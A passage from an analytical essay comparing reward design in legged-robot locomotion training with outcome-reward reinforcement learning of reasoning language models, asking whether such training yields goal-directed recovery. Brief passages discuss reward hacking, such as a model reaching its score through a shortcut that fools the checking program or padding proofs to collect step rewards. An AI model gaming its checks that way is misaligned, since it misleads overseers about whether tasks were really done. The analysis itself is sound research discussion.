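A defender of the argument can fairly reply that no reward term in the table specifies a recovery move, such as a sidestep or a crossing of the legs. Rudin and colleagues deliberately kept anything specific to a gait out of the rewards and the actions. Nearly three quarters of the reward lost just after the shove comes from the speed term, which measures the result, and the rest comes from the penalties on rolling and bouncing. So the policy does work out its own means, as premise 3 requires.

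The reward still favors some ways of moving over others. If one leg pushes back with 80 newton-metres at each of its three joints, the torque penalty is 3 × 80² × 0.00002 = 0.38, slightly more than the penalties for the roll and bounce combined. The reward didn't prescribe a gait. ANYmal's policies always settled on a trot, but some dragged a leg or carried the body too high or too low until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the reward weights. To make Cassie, a two-legged robot, walk in the same simulator, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

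### Guiding without changing the goal

Adding a guiding term to the reward can change what the policy learns to do. A robot that gets a bonus for every metre it moves towards a door, and no penalty for moving away, can collect the bonus forever by walking in circles. In the 1990s, a simulated cyclist trained with this kind of reward learned to ride in a loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of guiding term that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which gives every state s a number, for example a higher one for states nearer the door. On moving from s to the next state s′, the robot receives an extra reward of

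F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

It gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Adding these rewards over a whole trajectory, with the usual discounting, gives

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. The robot doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

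With γ = 1 and a potential equal to minus the sideways error, the earlier shove gives a reward of −1, and the recovery gives +0.5 when the error halves and another +0.5 when it disappears. Each correction is rewarded immediately, but a robot would gain no net reward by wobbling on purpose and then recovering. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express the same idea as a test: without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around any cycle of states.

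The torque penalty fails this test. A steady stride returns the robot to the same joint positions and speeds, but the motors apply torque throughout, so every stride incurs a net penalty. This can change which policy is best. Suppose one gait follows the commanded speed exactly and uses 30 newton-metres at each of 12 joints, while another lags by 0.1 metres per second and uses 25. Counting only the speed and torque terms, the exact gait receives a reward of 1 − 0.216 = 0.784 and the lagging one receives 0.961 − 0.150 = 0.811. Without the torque term, the exact gait would receive the higher reward. The penalty on joint motion also fails the test, because it accumulates over each stride and later motion never cancels it.

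The engineers want smooth motion as well as speed, so this doesn't make the penalties a mistake. A term that lacks Ng and colleagues' form also doesn't always change the best policy. They proved that it may do so unless more is known about the environment, and the online text *Reward Shaping* notes that even this result depends on an assumption about how states can follow one another.

Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so how much the form of the reward matters in practice is a separate question. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested this on a simulated running humanoid, using code that Rudin and colleagues had released. They started with rewards for speed and smoothness and added three guiding terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. In one version the robot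 received these terms directly at every step, and in the other it received only the changes in them. They trained each version ten times.

Both versions cured a fault of the policies trained without guidance, which ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. But the direct version ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the specified value, while the potential-based version settled at 0.639. When Jeon and colleagues increased the weights of the direct terms, the policy sacrificed the original rewards to satisfy them. Too large a reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based terms tolerated a much wider range of weights, though they sped up learning only slightly. (The test was not quite a pure one. Discounting the potentials made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues set γ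 to 1 in the guiding terms, which technically gives up the guarantee.)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for algorithms that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring, adding potential-based rewards has exactly the same effect as starting with higher or lower estimates. Potential-based rewards therefore give the learner a head start, whereas a direct reward for height remains part of what the policy is optimizing after training has found a good gait.

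So a robot rewarded directly for good posture may recover its posture after a push because posture earns reward, whether or not it helps the robot get anywhere. Valkyrie and iCub both had such rewards. ANYmal is a better case for the argument because most of the reward it regains after a shove comes from the speed term.

### One score for every token

R1-Zero's reward also has a guiding term, for putting the reasoning between its markers, but it has no equivalent of ANYmal's step-by-step feedback on balance. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the usual reward as zero for every token except the last, which receives a score between 0 and 1. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage.

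Suppose R1-Zero writes 6,000 tokens on the geometry problem from the first section. It uses 400 of them on a wrong construction, notices the mistake, starts again and reaches the correct answer. If four of the 16 responses are correct, all 6,000 tokens get an advantage of +1.73, including the 400 on the wrong construction. Another response might catch the same mistake but then copy a number wrongly in the last line. All of its tokens get −0.58, including those where it caught the mistake.

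Averaged over many responses, however, useful tokens do receive a higher advantage. Suppose that every response to some question makes the same mistake, and that the model then rechecks its work one time in five. If it succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it rechecks and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't, its average success rate is 20 per cent. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 for rechecking and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for continuing without rechecking. In a group of 16 responses, about three recheck and two of those succeed, compared with one of the other thirteen. Training therefore makes rechecking more likely, even though no reward is given for rechecking itself.

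Outcome rewards make the training signal noisy. Whether the model writes "so" or "thus" makes no difference to the answer, and the average advantage of that choice is zero. But in any one response, the choice gets the same credit or blame as the decision to recheck. Longer responses contain more such choices, and training needs many responses for their effects to cancel out.

PPO, the algorithm used to train ANYmal, reduces this problem. Its temporal-difference error, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), is the reward plus a shaping term of exactly the form Ng and colleagues described, with the critic's forecast V as the potential. If the critic is accurate, a good step gets credit when the robot takes it. GRPO has no critic, so it cannot use this method to spread the final score over the steps that contributed to it.

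Designers of language-model training can also reward individual steps, an approach called process reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares process reward with outcome reward on a small task in which a model must write a path through a network of points. With outcome reward, the model gets 1 if it reaches the target and the whole path is valid. With process reward, it gets 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each move between points that aren't connected. If one of ten moves is impossible, the outcome reward is 0 and doesn't show which move was wrong, whereas the process reward assigns −1 to that move.

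A line of reasoning is harder to check than a connection between two points. *RAPID* (2025) omits process rewards because it is hard to tell from a partial output whether the model is on the right track. DeepSeek dropped the critic partly for the same reason. *IAPO* (2026) instead credits each token according to an estimate of how much information it contributes about the correct answer, aiming to shorten the reasoning without reducing accuracy.

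### How much a single score can teach

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a policy learns only about one bit per trajectory from outcome reward. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One of the paper's training runs used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, with 32 responses to each, which gives about 320,000 bits. At the same rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses give 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

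The reasoning behind the estimate starts from the REINFORCE update, which multiplies a direction in the network's weights by the advantage. The direction depends on the policy and on the response it happened to write. Someone who already knew the policy and its training history would learn nothing from the direction about what the reward function prefers. Only the advantage carries that information. If G is the update, R the unknown reward function and B the number of values the advantage can take, then

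I(G; R | history) ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B.

Here I is the information the update gives about the reward function, and H is the average information gained by learning the advantage. If the advantage can take only two values, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, the limit is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

In practice it is usually lower, because a score that is easy to predict carries little information. When the model has a probability p of success, a right-or-wrong score carries

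H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is a full bit at 50 per cent, 0.81 at 25 per cent, 0.08 at 1 per cent and zero if the model never succeeds.

Supervised training on text provides far more information than outcome rewards do. Thinking Machines estimates roughly one bit per token, so a text of several thousand tokens provides several thousand bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates about three bits per token for most of pretraining, but less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. For tasks that take a person more than an hour, he expects less than one bit per million tokens.

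The estimate is an upper bound on information about the reward function and doesn't measure how much the policy's behaviour changes, so it doesn't imply that outcome reward can teach a model very little. A single bit could in principle settle whether a model should always recheck its work or never do so, which would affect thousands of tokens in every later response. If the model already knows how to recheck, training only has to supply the information that rechecking is worthwhile. R1-Zero started from a strong pretrained model, and a modest number of bits was enough to improve its AIME score fivefold.

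The content of the information matters as well as the amount. Most of the information in a page of text concerns which words its author chose, and little of it helps a model to solve problems, whereas a score for success is always about the task. Ord raises this objection to his own comparison, contrasting the result of a task with the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He also warns that a higher limit on the information a model can receive doesn't guarantee that it learns more.

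The limit of one bit per trajectory also does not apply to all reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines applies it only to policy-gradient algorithms with one reward at the end, and suggests that a system that also learned to predict its observations might get more information from each trajectory. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) adds that rewards on individual tokens could raise the limit in proportion to the length of the response, so the limit depends on how the reward is designed.

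By the same count, ANYmal's run produced about 147 million rewards. That number overstates its advantage, because consecutive rewards are only 0.02 seconds apart, and a robot that is tilting now will still be tilting a moment later. When Rudin and colleagues used fewer robots and more steps from each, keeping the batch the same size, the policies gradually got worse, which they attributed to the similarity of samples from the same robot.

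If each reward had a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, and the correlation shrank by the same factor with each further step, 1,000 rewards would estimate the average reward only as precisely as 26 independent ones. The whole locomotion run would then be equivalent to about 3.8 million independent rewards, fewer than R1-Zero's 5.3 million scores. This rough calculation doesn't measure the information in either run, because the 0.95 is an assumption and a robot's reward can take many more than two values, but it does show that counting rewards is a poor way to compare the runs.

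The comparison is also difficult because Schulman and colleagues' limit concerns what an update reveals about the reward function. ANYmal's reward function is a fixed formula with nine weights, and most of what the robot has to learn is how its legs behave on uneven ground. Dense reward helps because it reflects an action's effect before hundreds of later actions have had theirs.

### Open means and weak signals

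On one reading of these differences, outcome reward makes goal-directedness more likely in language models than in robots. R1-Zero's reward for correctness has no equivalent of the torque penalty, so extra effort within the length limit does not lower the score. After a mistake, a new approach with a 10 per cent chance of success has an expected score of 0.1, whereas giving up scores 0, so the reward favours persistence by any means available. A policy that reaches one result in many ways also fits the behavioural definition of goal-directedness better than one that keeps its speed and posture near specified values.

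However, "any means available" includes some that the designers would not choose. A lucky guess or a shortcut that fools the checking program gets the same score as a careful repair. Training on outcomes might therefore teach a model to keep trying to get the score, which will look like persistence in solving the problem only as long as getting the score requires solving it.

The opposite reading is that the signal is too weak to create a disposition the model doesn't already have. Suppose the model rechecks after a mistake only once in 10,000 responses. With 512 responses per training step, rechecking would occur about once in 20 steps, and even then the response might fail for some other reason. R1-Zero also gets nothing for a repair that is nearly right. ANYmal has less of this problem because a robot that reduces its sideways error from 1 metre per second to 0.9 earns slightly more at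 the next step, even if it falls a second later, so training can build a recovery out of partial ones.

This worry has theoretical support. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, any training method that relies on outcome reward may need exponentially many scores to improve much on the pretrained model. An exponential can arise when a solution needs many correct choices. If it needs 20 and the model gets each one right half of the time, the model succeeds about once in a million attempts. The paper also finds that checking the response after each token can remove the exponential dependence on length. The worst case need not be typical, though, and R1-Zero could already solve some AIME problems before its reinforcement learning began.

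The two readings are compatible, because one concerns which policies would score best and the other concerns whether training can find them. Outcome reward gives a high score to any successful recovery, but it can strengthen only recoveries that the model already makes occasionally. This supports a weaker form of premise 2 for language models, in which reinforcement learning makes existing recoveries more frequent.

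Even that may not extend far beyond the training tasks. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces great ability in the areas it covers and little elsewhere. He recalls that training DeepMind's early game-playing systems on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. If he is right, a model could learn to recover from errors in algebra without becoming more persistent at booking a flight.

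Premise 4 is more doubtful. The robots were rewarded almost immediately for each small correction as they learned to recover, whereas R1-Zero was rewarded only after its final answer. The robots' success is therefore little evidence of what reinforcement learning can do with such delayed rewards. A robot that learned to keep its balance from a single score at the end of its walk would be a closer match.

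## Robots rewarded only at the end, language models rewarded along the way

Some of the engineers who worked on ANYmal's 2021 run later tested what the robot could learn from a late reward. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave the robot a target and six seconds to reach it, and rewarded its position only in the last second. Conversely, developers training language models sometimes add partial credit or feedback on individual steps to the final score. These cases help separate the effects of reward timing from those of other differences between robots and language models.

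### Six seconds to reach a target

At the start of each training episode, the simulator picked a target between 1 and 5 metres away. The policy observed where the target lay relative to the robot's body and how much time was left, along with the usual measurements of the body, joints and terrain. With d the distance to the target, T the length of the episode and Tᵣ the length of the rewarded period, the task reward at time t was

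r = (1/Tᵣ) × 1/(1 + d²) if t > T − Tᵣ, and 0 before that.

T was 6 seconds and Tᵣ was 1 second. During that last second, a robot standing on the target received a reward of 1, a robot half a metre away received 0.8, and a robot 3 metres away received 0.1. If the policy acted 50 times a second, as in 2021, the first 250 of its 300 actions earned no task reward. If the rewarded period was too short to make the robot stop at the target, the policy learned to jump or lean towards it at the last moment, which would have made a real robot crash.

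This reward had no term for balance. The other permanent terms penalized joint acceleration, torque, collisions, abrupt changes of action, hard foot movements and standing idle far from the target. A robot that crashed early avoided most of these penalties, so the main reason to stay upright was the task reward, which it would never collect if it crashed. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a robot to stay upright for a reward that is seconds away. This supports premise 2 in a setting closer to R1-Zero's than the 2021 run was, although Rudin and colleagues did not measure recovery from pushes.

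They compared this policy with two others in simulation. One followed velocity commands, as in 2021, and the other received the position reward throughout the episode (Tᵣ = T). The robot had to cross 4 metres of terrain within 8 seconds. The table gives the hardest version of each terrain that each policy solved at least 95 per cent of the time.

| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Position reward throughout | Position reward in the last second |
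|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of a step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope, angle | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk around, length | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The scoring favoured the velocity-tracking policy, which passed if the robot covered 4 metres, even if it then crashed. The policy rewarded only at the end had to finish within half a metre of a target 5 metres away, without crashing.

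Velocity tracking is a different task from reaching a target. A robot has to speed up before it jumps a wide gap, and it slows down when it lands. A policy commanded to move at a steady one metre per second loses reward for both. The improvement from 0.15 to 0.65 metres therefore comes from replacing the speed command with a target. The two position-rewarded policies had the same task, so the further improvement to 1.2 metres is better evidence about the timing of rewards. That comparison is still imperfect, because the policy with the continuous reward did not receive the remaining time as an input and the researchers did not tune it further.

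The robot ANYmal trotted when trained to track velocity, but both policies rewarded for position developed an asymmetric, three-phase gait. The trot seems to have disappeared because the task changed, not because of when the reward was given.

### Why the late reward worked better

Less frequent reward led to better climbing and jumping, but moving the reward to the last second also changed which behaviour scored best. Suppose a leap over a gap reaches the target in 2 seconds but ends in a fall one time in five, while a safe way round takes 5 seconds. Ignoring penalties, discounting and the small rewards earned on the way, the last-second reward averages 0.8 for the leap and 1 for the safe route. If the same reward is spread over all six seconds, the leap averages 0.8 × 4/6 = 0.53 and the safe route only 1/6 = 0.17.

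The continuous reward therefore favours early arrival. Rudin and colleagues expected it to produce needlessly aggressive motion, and they did not run that policy on the real robot for fear of damage. The reward also discourages detours. A robot stuck behind a wall 2 metres from its target scores 0.2 on the distance formula, and sidestepping to 2.5 metres from the target lowers the score to 0.14. That may be why the continuous version failed on the obstacles.

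The experiment therefore doesn't show that frequent feedback is harmful. A potential-based reward, of the kind Ng and colleagues described, could reward the robot at every step for changes in its distance without changing which policy is best. The 2022 comparison didn't include such a reward, so it cannot separate the effect of frequent feedback from the effect of rewarding speed.

### What the robot needed besides the final reward

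Early in training, the robot earned a reward for moving toward the target in addition to the final reward. It was the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the line to the target, so it ranged from 1 for walking straight at the target to −1 for walking directly away. The training code removed this extra reward once the task reward reached half of its maximum.

Rudin and colleagues penalised standing idle to counter a side effect of discounting. Walking incurs more penalties than standing, and PPO gives later penalties less weight, so the policy learned to wait and then sprint for the target at the last moment. The idling penalty subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the robot moved more slowly than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.

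Even with this help, training was unstable, and a different random seed could make a run fail. The critic had trouble predicting whether a robot in the middle of an episode would reach the target without crashing. DeepSeek trained without a critic partly because of a similar difficulty. The robot's engineers kept the critic but doubled the number of steps per update and shortened episodes from 20 seconds to 6. The 2,000 updates still took only about an hour.

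In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) placed a target 1 to 3 metres from a simulated robot and rewarded the robot only when it was within 50 centimetres of the target. With that reward alone, none of their robots learned the task in 20,000 episodes, or about 111 hours of movement. When the robots also practised walking forwards, walking backwards and standing, with a separate reward for each skill, those with four or six legs learned to reach the target in roughly 800 episodes and the bipeds in roughly 2,000.

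A robot in this experiment received the reward as soon as it came close to the target, but an untrained robot hardly ever came close, so the reward was scarce rather than late. The 2022 formula has less of this problem, since finishing 2 metres from the target earns twice as much as finishing 3 metres away. R1-Zero's accuracy reward gives no extra credit for a wrong answer that is nearly correct.

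### Later robots

Later work has kept the idea of a target but seldom relies on the final reward alone. The purest case is the navigation part of a system that Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *ANYmal Parkour*, built for obstacle courses. They first trained five separate policies for walking, jumping, crouching, climbing up and climbing down. A navigation policy then chose among these skills five times a second and gave the active skill a position, a heading and a time limit. Its task reward came only at the last step:

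0.15 × (40 if the robot is within 0.4 metres of the target, otherwise 0, minus the distance in metres).

A robot that finishes 0.3 metres from its target receives a reward of 5.96, and one that finishes 3 metres away receives −0.45. This makes the reward almost pass-or-fail, much like the reward for a checked answer in mathematics. On three test courses, the policy succeeded in 96 to 98 per cent of attempts, compared with 61 to 95 per cent for command sequences handwritten by the researchers.

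Training began with targets close to the robot and moved them farther away as the reward rose. Without this easier practice, the robot got stuck in front of large obstacles. The navigation policy also didn't have to discover how to climb, because the robot had already learned the five skills separately. Each skill was trained with rewards near the end of its own episodes, along with many reward terms at every step, including one for moving towards the target.

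More recent designs bring back even more frequent feedback. In *Motion Priors Reimagined*, Zhang, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained ANYmal with a position reward near the end of each interval. They considered this too sparse by itself, so they added a reward for speed towards the target. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to climb onto platforms higher than its legs are long. They argue that a reward given only on completion is too sparse for a robot to discover which contacts between its limbs and the platform will hold. Their reward is 0 for each step that improves on the best progress so far and −1 for every other step.

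Suppose the robot's hips rise to 45 centimetres, sink to 43 and rise to 45 again. If every upward movement were rewarded, the second rise would be too, so the robot could collect more reward by bobbing up and down. Under the *APEX* reward, bobbing only adds penalties. But this reward also affects how the robot climbs. The robot receives no penalty if it gains 10 centimetres over 100 small steps, but a total penalty of 99 if it gains them in one step and holds still for the other 99.

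Two other systems keep velocity commands but change how they are chosen or rewarded. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) warns that a humanoid given random velocity commands may learn to spin on the spot instead of crossing an obstacle. It instead computes the commanded velocity from the position of a reachable patch of flat ground. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a robot that never crossed the terrain when trained on velocity tracking alone. The designers couldn't use a position reward because the robot couldn't measure its position in the world, so they added a bonus for keeping its forward speed within a band around the command. Engineers time rewards to suit the sensors and the task, and no single arrangement is typical of walking robots.

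### What detours and climbing show

Detours are better evidence of goal-directedness than push recovery. A robot can recover from a push by repeatedly correcting its current error, but it can't get around a wall if it only ever moves closer to its target. In *ANYmal Parkour*, the robot had to reach the top of a box and return. On the way down, the navigation policy took the direct route for boxes up to about a metre high, and increasingly chose a longer, safer route for taller ones. On the way up, it switched to the longer route at lower box heights. On a U-shaped course with a gap too wide to jump, the robot reached the target by first walking away from it.

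The climbing skill is also flexible. The robot usually puts a front foot on the box, pulls its body upright and jumps until a hind leg lands on top, but if that leg slips, it can catch itself with a knee. Hoeller and colleagues also report that the real robot fell off a box, stood up and completed the course, although a fall ended the episode in training. This was a demonstration, and they give no success rate for it. Even so, these results meet the behavioural definition of goal-directedness more fully than the humanoids' recoveries from shoves.

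A final reward permits many routes, but it doesn't by itself make a policy use them. Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, gave a small four-legged robot the same six-second task with a box in the way. They trained a set of skills with an extra reward for differing from one another. When they asked for a lot of variety, some skills went round the box and others jumped over it. When they asked for little, every skill took the shortest path, over the top. Another term in their reward favoured moving towards the target, which may have contributed to this. A policy that always uses the same good route can still be goal-directed if it changes route when the old one stops working, which is what the box-height experiment tests.

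The representational sense is harder to establish. The designers supply the target's position and the remaining time as inputs, so the policy represents the end roughly as a thermostat represents its setting. It is uncertain whether the policy also represents where its actions will lead. Hoeller and colleagues describe the navigation policy as aware of what each skill can do. But training covered boxes of many heights, and a learned association between tall boxes and long routes would produce the same detours. The robot also adapted when people pulled obstacles away during a run, even though no obstacles had moved in training. A policy that chooses again from the current view five times a second could do this without predicting anything.

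In one of the 2022 tests, Rudin and colleagues made the robot walk continuously by keeping its target 3 metres ahead and its remaining time constant. In simulation, it followed this unreachable target for 100 metres, and it went faster when they set a shorter time. We would expect this from a policy that responds to its current inputs, and it is no evidence that the robot keeps track of a fixed place in the world. A more informative experiment would change an action's result without changing how the scene looks, for example by making a familiar box collapse, and then test whether the robot chose another route on its next attempt.

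### Partial credit for a travel plan

For language models, the closest counterpart to these comparisons is an experiment that varies how much partial credit a finished task earns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses TravelPlanner, a test in which a model plans a trip with six tools for searching a database of flights, hotels and the like. A plan succeeds only if it respects the traveller's budget and preferences and passes every commonsense check, such as not inventing a restaurant.

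They trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and four different rewards:

- **All checks** adds the share of checks passed in each of the two categories to bonuses for passing a whole category and for complete success.
- **Whole categories** gives only the bonuses.
- **Success only** gives 1 for a completely successful plan and 0 for any other.
- **Curriculum** starts with the first of these rewards and moves to success only during training.

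A plan that meets all the traveller's requirements but fails one of eight commonsense checks earns 0.875 + 1 + 1 = 2.875 under the all-checks reward, 1 under whole categories and 0 under success only. The next table gives the percentage of 1,000 test trips that each model planned successfully, and then its average score on seven sets of factual questions, which it could search Wikipedia to answer.

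| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | All checks | Whole categories | Success only | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, trips | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3 billion, trips | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7 billion, trips | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
| 1.5 billion, questions | 11.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| 3 billion, questions | 30.7 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
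| 7 billion, questions | 41.9 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 |

Training on trips with the success-only reward raised the three models' scores by 27, 34 and 41 points. The best alternative beat it by only 1 to 3 points, and with 1,000 test trips, two equally good models could easily differ by 2 points through chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that success-only feedback is insufficient for long tasks because it was never the best reward for trips, but that is a stronger claim than these results support. The smaller models did best with the curriculum and the largest with the all-checks reward, but for training on trips, the choice of reward mattered far less than whether there was any reinforcement learning at all.

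The choice of reward mattered more on the unfamiliar questions. The 7-billion model lost 5 points with the all-checks reward, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the travel task. But it also lost 3 points when rewarded only for success, so partial credit cannot be the whole explanation. The smaller models improved on these questions with every reward. Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning helps only in the areas it covers is too pessimistic for these smaller models, though answering questions with a search engine has much in common with planning a trip from a database.

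Wu and colleagues call the all-checks reward dense, but all four rewards score only the finished plan, so the study doesn't test the effect of when rewards are given. The robot's final-distance score was likewise given only at the end, and it also gave credit for near misses.

The models also needed help to get started. Before any training on the task, they planned between 0 and 0.1 per cent of the trips successfully. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on every query, less than 1 per cent of its groups of eight responses contain a success, and it learns nothing from the other groups when only success is rewarded. Wu and colleagues therefore first trained the models to imitate 1,198 successful plans by a stronger model. This raised the success rate to 19.7 per cent, at which about 83 per cent of groups would contain a success by the same calculation. The robot's temporary reward for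 walking towards the target served a similar purpose.

### Feedback on steps and tokens

Process reward gives a language model something closer to the step-by-step feedback ANYmal receives. One source of process reward is a step-level reward model, a second network that judges each step of a response. Its training data can come from people who label steps as right or wrong, or from software that has the language model finish the same partial response many times and counts how often it reaches the correct answer.

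A quarter of responses to the earlier geometry problem succeed. Suppose the success rate falls to 5 per cent once the model has begun the wrong construction, and rises to 30 per cent once it has noticed the mistake and started afresh. If the reward for each step is the change in the chance of success, the wrong construction receives −0.20 and the fresh start +0.25. The model is thus rewarded for the repair even if it later copies a number wrongly and misses the answer. Because this reward is potential-based, the model gains nothing by making mistakes in order to repair them.

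A fixed bonus for every correct step would be less safe, since a language model could earn more by padding a proof with trivial steps, like the robot that walks in circles near a door. The language model could also exploit a reward model that scores steps, and DeepSeek scored answers with rules because of this kind of exploitation. Wu and colleagues suggested bonuses for individual steps to make rewards less sparse in long tasks, but did not try them.

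On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The model in training, called the student, writes a response, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how probable it would have made each of the student's tokens. The reward for a token a after the text s is

log π_teacher(a|s) − log π_student(a|s).

Suppose the student has just made a mistake, and its next token continues without correcting it. If the student gave this token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is log(0.05/0.6) = −2.48. Suppose instead that the next token begins a recheck of the work. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the reward is +2.30. On average, the student's reward is highest when its probabilities match the teacher's.

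This is close to DAgger, the imitation method from the kart game, with the teacher model in place of the human expert. Premise 1 therefore holds, and feedback arrives at the moment of recovery, as it did for ANYmal. But the student learns to respond as the teacher would, whether or not that leads to success. If the student becomes good at recovering from its mistakes, that may be because the teacher already was, which would leave open how the teacher learned.

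## How far ahead training assigns credit

Training can favour a recovery only if it connects the recovery with the reward that follows. With ANYmal's settings, training makes that connection over about two seconds of walking, whereas language-model recipes credit the first token of a response with a result that may come 10,000 tokens later. Researchers call both lengths "horizons", but the word has several meanings, and the gap between robots and language models depends on which meaning is used.

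The simplest measure of a horizon is clock time. An ANYmal episode lasts up to 20 seconds, and a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 10,000 tokens in just over three minutes, so the two are not very far apart. A horizon can also be measured in actions, of which the robot takes 1,000 and the language model 10,000. A third measure is the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still affect the credit given to the current action. The last is the number of choices that affect the result, which is the hardest to count because some actions make no difference and several neighbouring actions may amount to a single choice.

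Evaluators also use "horizon" to describe what a finished model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" that measures whole tasks by how long they take a person. A model's score depends on much besides the discount factor, so we can't infer from a long time horizon how far back training assigned credit.

### ANYmal's two seconds

With γ = 0.99, a reward k steps ahead counts 0.99ᵏ times as much as an immediate one. ANYmal acts 50 times a second, which gives these weights:

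| Time until the reward | Steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 25 | 78% |
| 1 second | 50 | 61% |
| 2 seconds | 100 | 37% |
| 5 seconds | 250 | 8% |
| 20 seconds | 1,000 | 0.004% |

With γ = 0.99 and 50 actions per second, the discount horizon is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, or 2 seconds. A reward's influence declines gradually with delay, and rewards more than five seconds away have little influence. The horizon in seconds also depends on the control rate, so a robot that acted 25 times a second with the same γ would have a discount horizon of 4 seconds.

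PPO's advantage estimator relies on observed rewards over an even shorter time. Each temporal-difference error δ counts γλ = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 times as much as the one before it, so the estimator uses these errors over about 1/(1 − 0.9405) = 17 steps, or a third of a second. Beyond that, it relies mainly on the critic's predictions.

Suppose ANYmal places a foot badly and falls 1.5 seconds later. The fall comes 75 time steps after the misstep, but each robot contributes only 24 time steps to a batch. During steady walking, the critic predicts a future reward of about 3. If the prediction drops to 1.5 as soon as the foot lands, the temporal-difference error is 0.03 + 0.99 × 1.5 − 3 = −1.485, and the misstep gets a large negative advantage before the robot falls. If the prediction drops 20 time steps later, only 29 per cent of the error counts towards the misstep's advantage. If it drops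 24 or more time steps later, none of the error does, because the batch has ended.

Assigning credit over two seconds thus depends on a critic that has learned which postures lead to falls. ANYmal's measurements suit this prediction because the body's speed and tilt largely determine what happens in the next second. Later consequences are harder to learn from. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robot arms, describes PPO as notoriously inefficient when horizons are long or rewards come late.

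### Language models without a discount

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for GRPO and a later variant, DAPO. Like R1-Zero's, these formulas contain no discount factor, so γ is in effect 1. The same is true of Wu and colleagues' 2026 recipe for tool-using agents.

With ANYmal's γ of 0.99, the beginning of a long response would be almost impossible to train, because a reward 10,000 tokens away would be multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Giving that reward the 37 per cent weight that a reward two seconds away has in ANYmal's training would require a γ of 0.9999.

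Discounting would also favour the shorter of two correct answers when the only reward comes at the end. With γ = 1, a correct proof of 12,000 tokens earns as much as one of 3,000, although DAPO separately adjusts the reward for overlong responses. In the robots rewarded at the end of an episode, discounting instead encouraged stalling.

The estimator's weighting may also explain DeepSeek's finding that PPO did badly on mathematics at λ = 0.95 and much better at λ = 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a token's credit depends mostly on prediction errors over about the next 20 tokens, perhaps one sentence, so the critic has to predict how that sentence will affect an answer thousands of tokens away. With λ = 1, the final score reaches every token at full weight, including the useless ones, so the longer reach doesn't make the credit more accurate.

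### Tokens, choices and turns

A model that writes 10,000 tokens does not make 10,000 separate decisions, because earlier tokens largely determine some of the later ones. Once it has written "hypoten", for example, the rest of "hypotenuse" follows almost automatically. If only a few tokens matter, a comparison based on token counts exaggerates how far ahead training has to assign credit.

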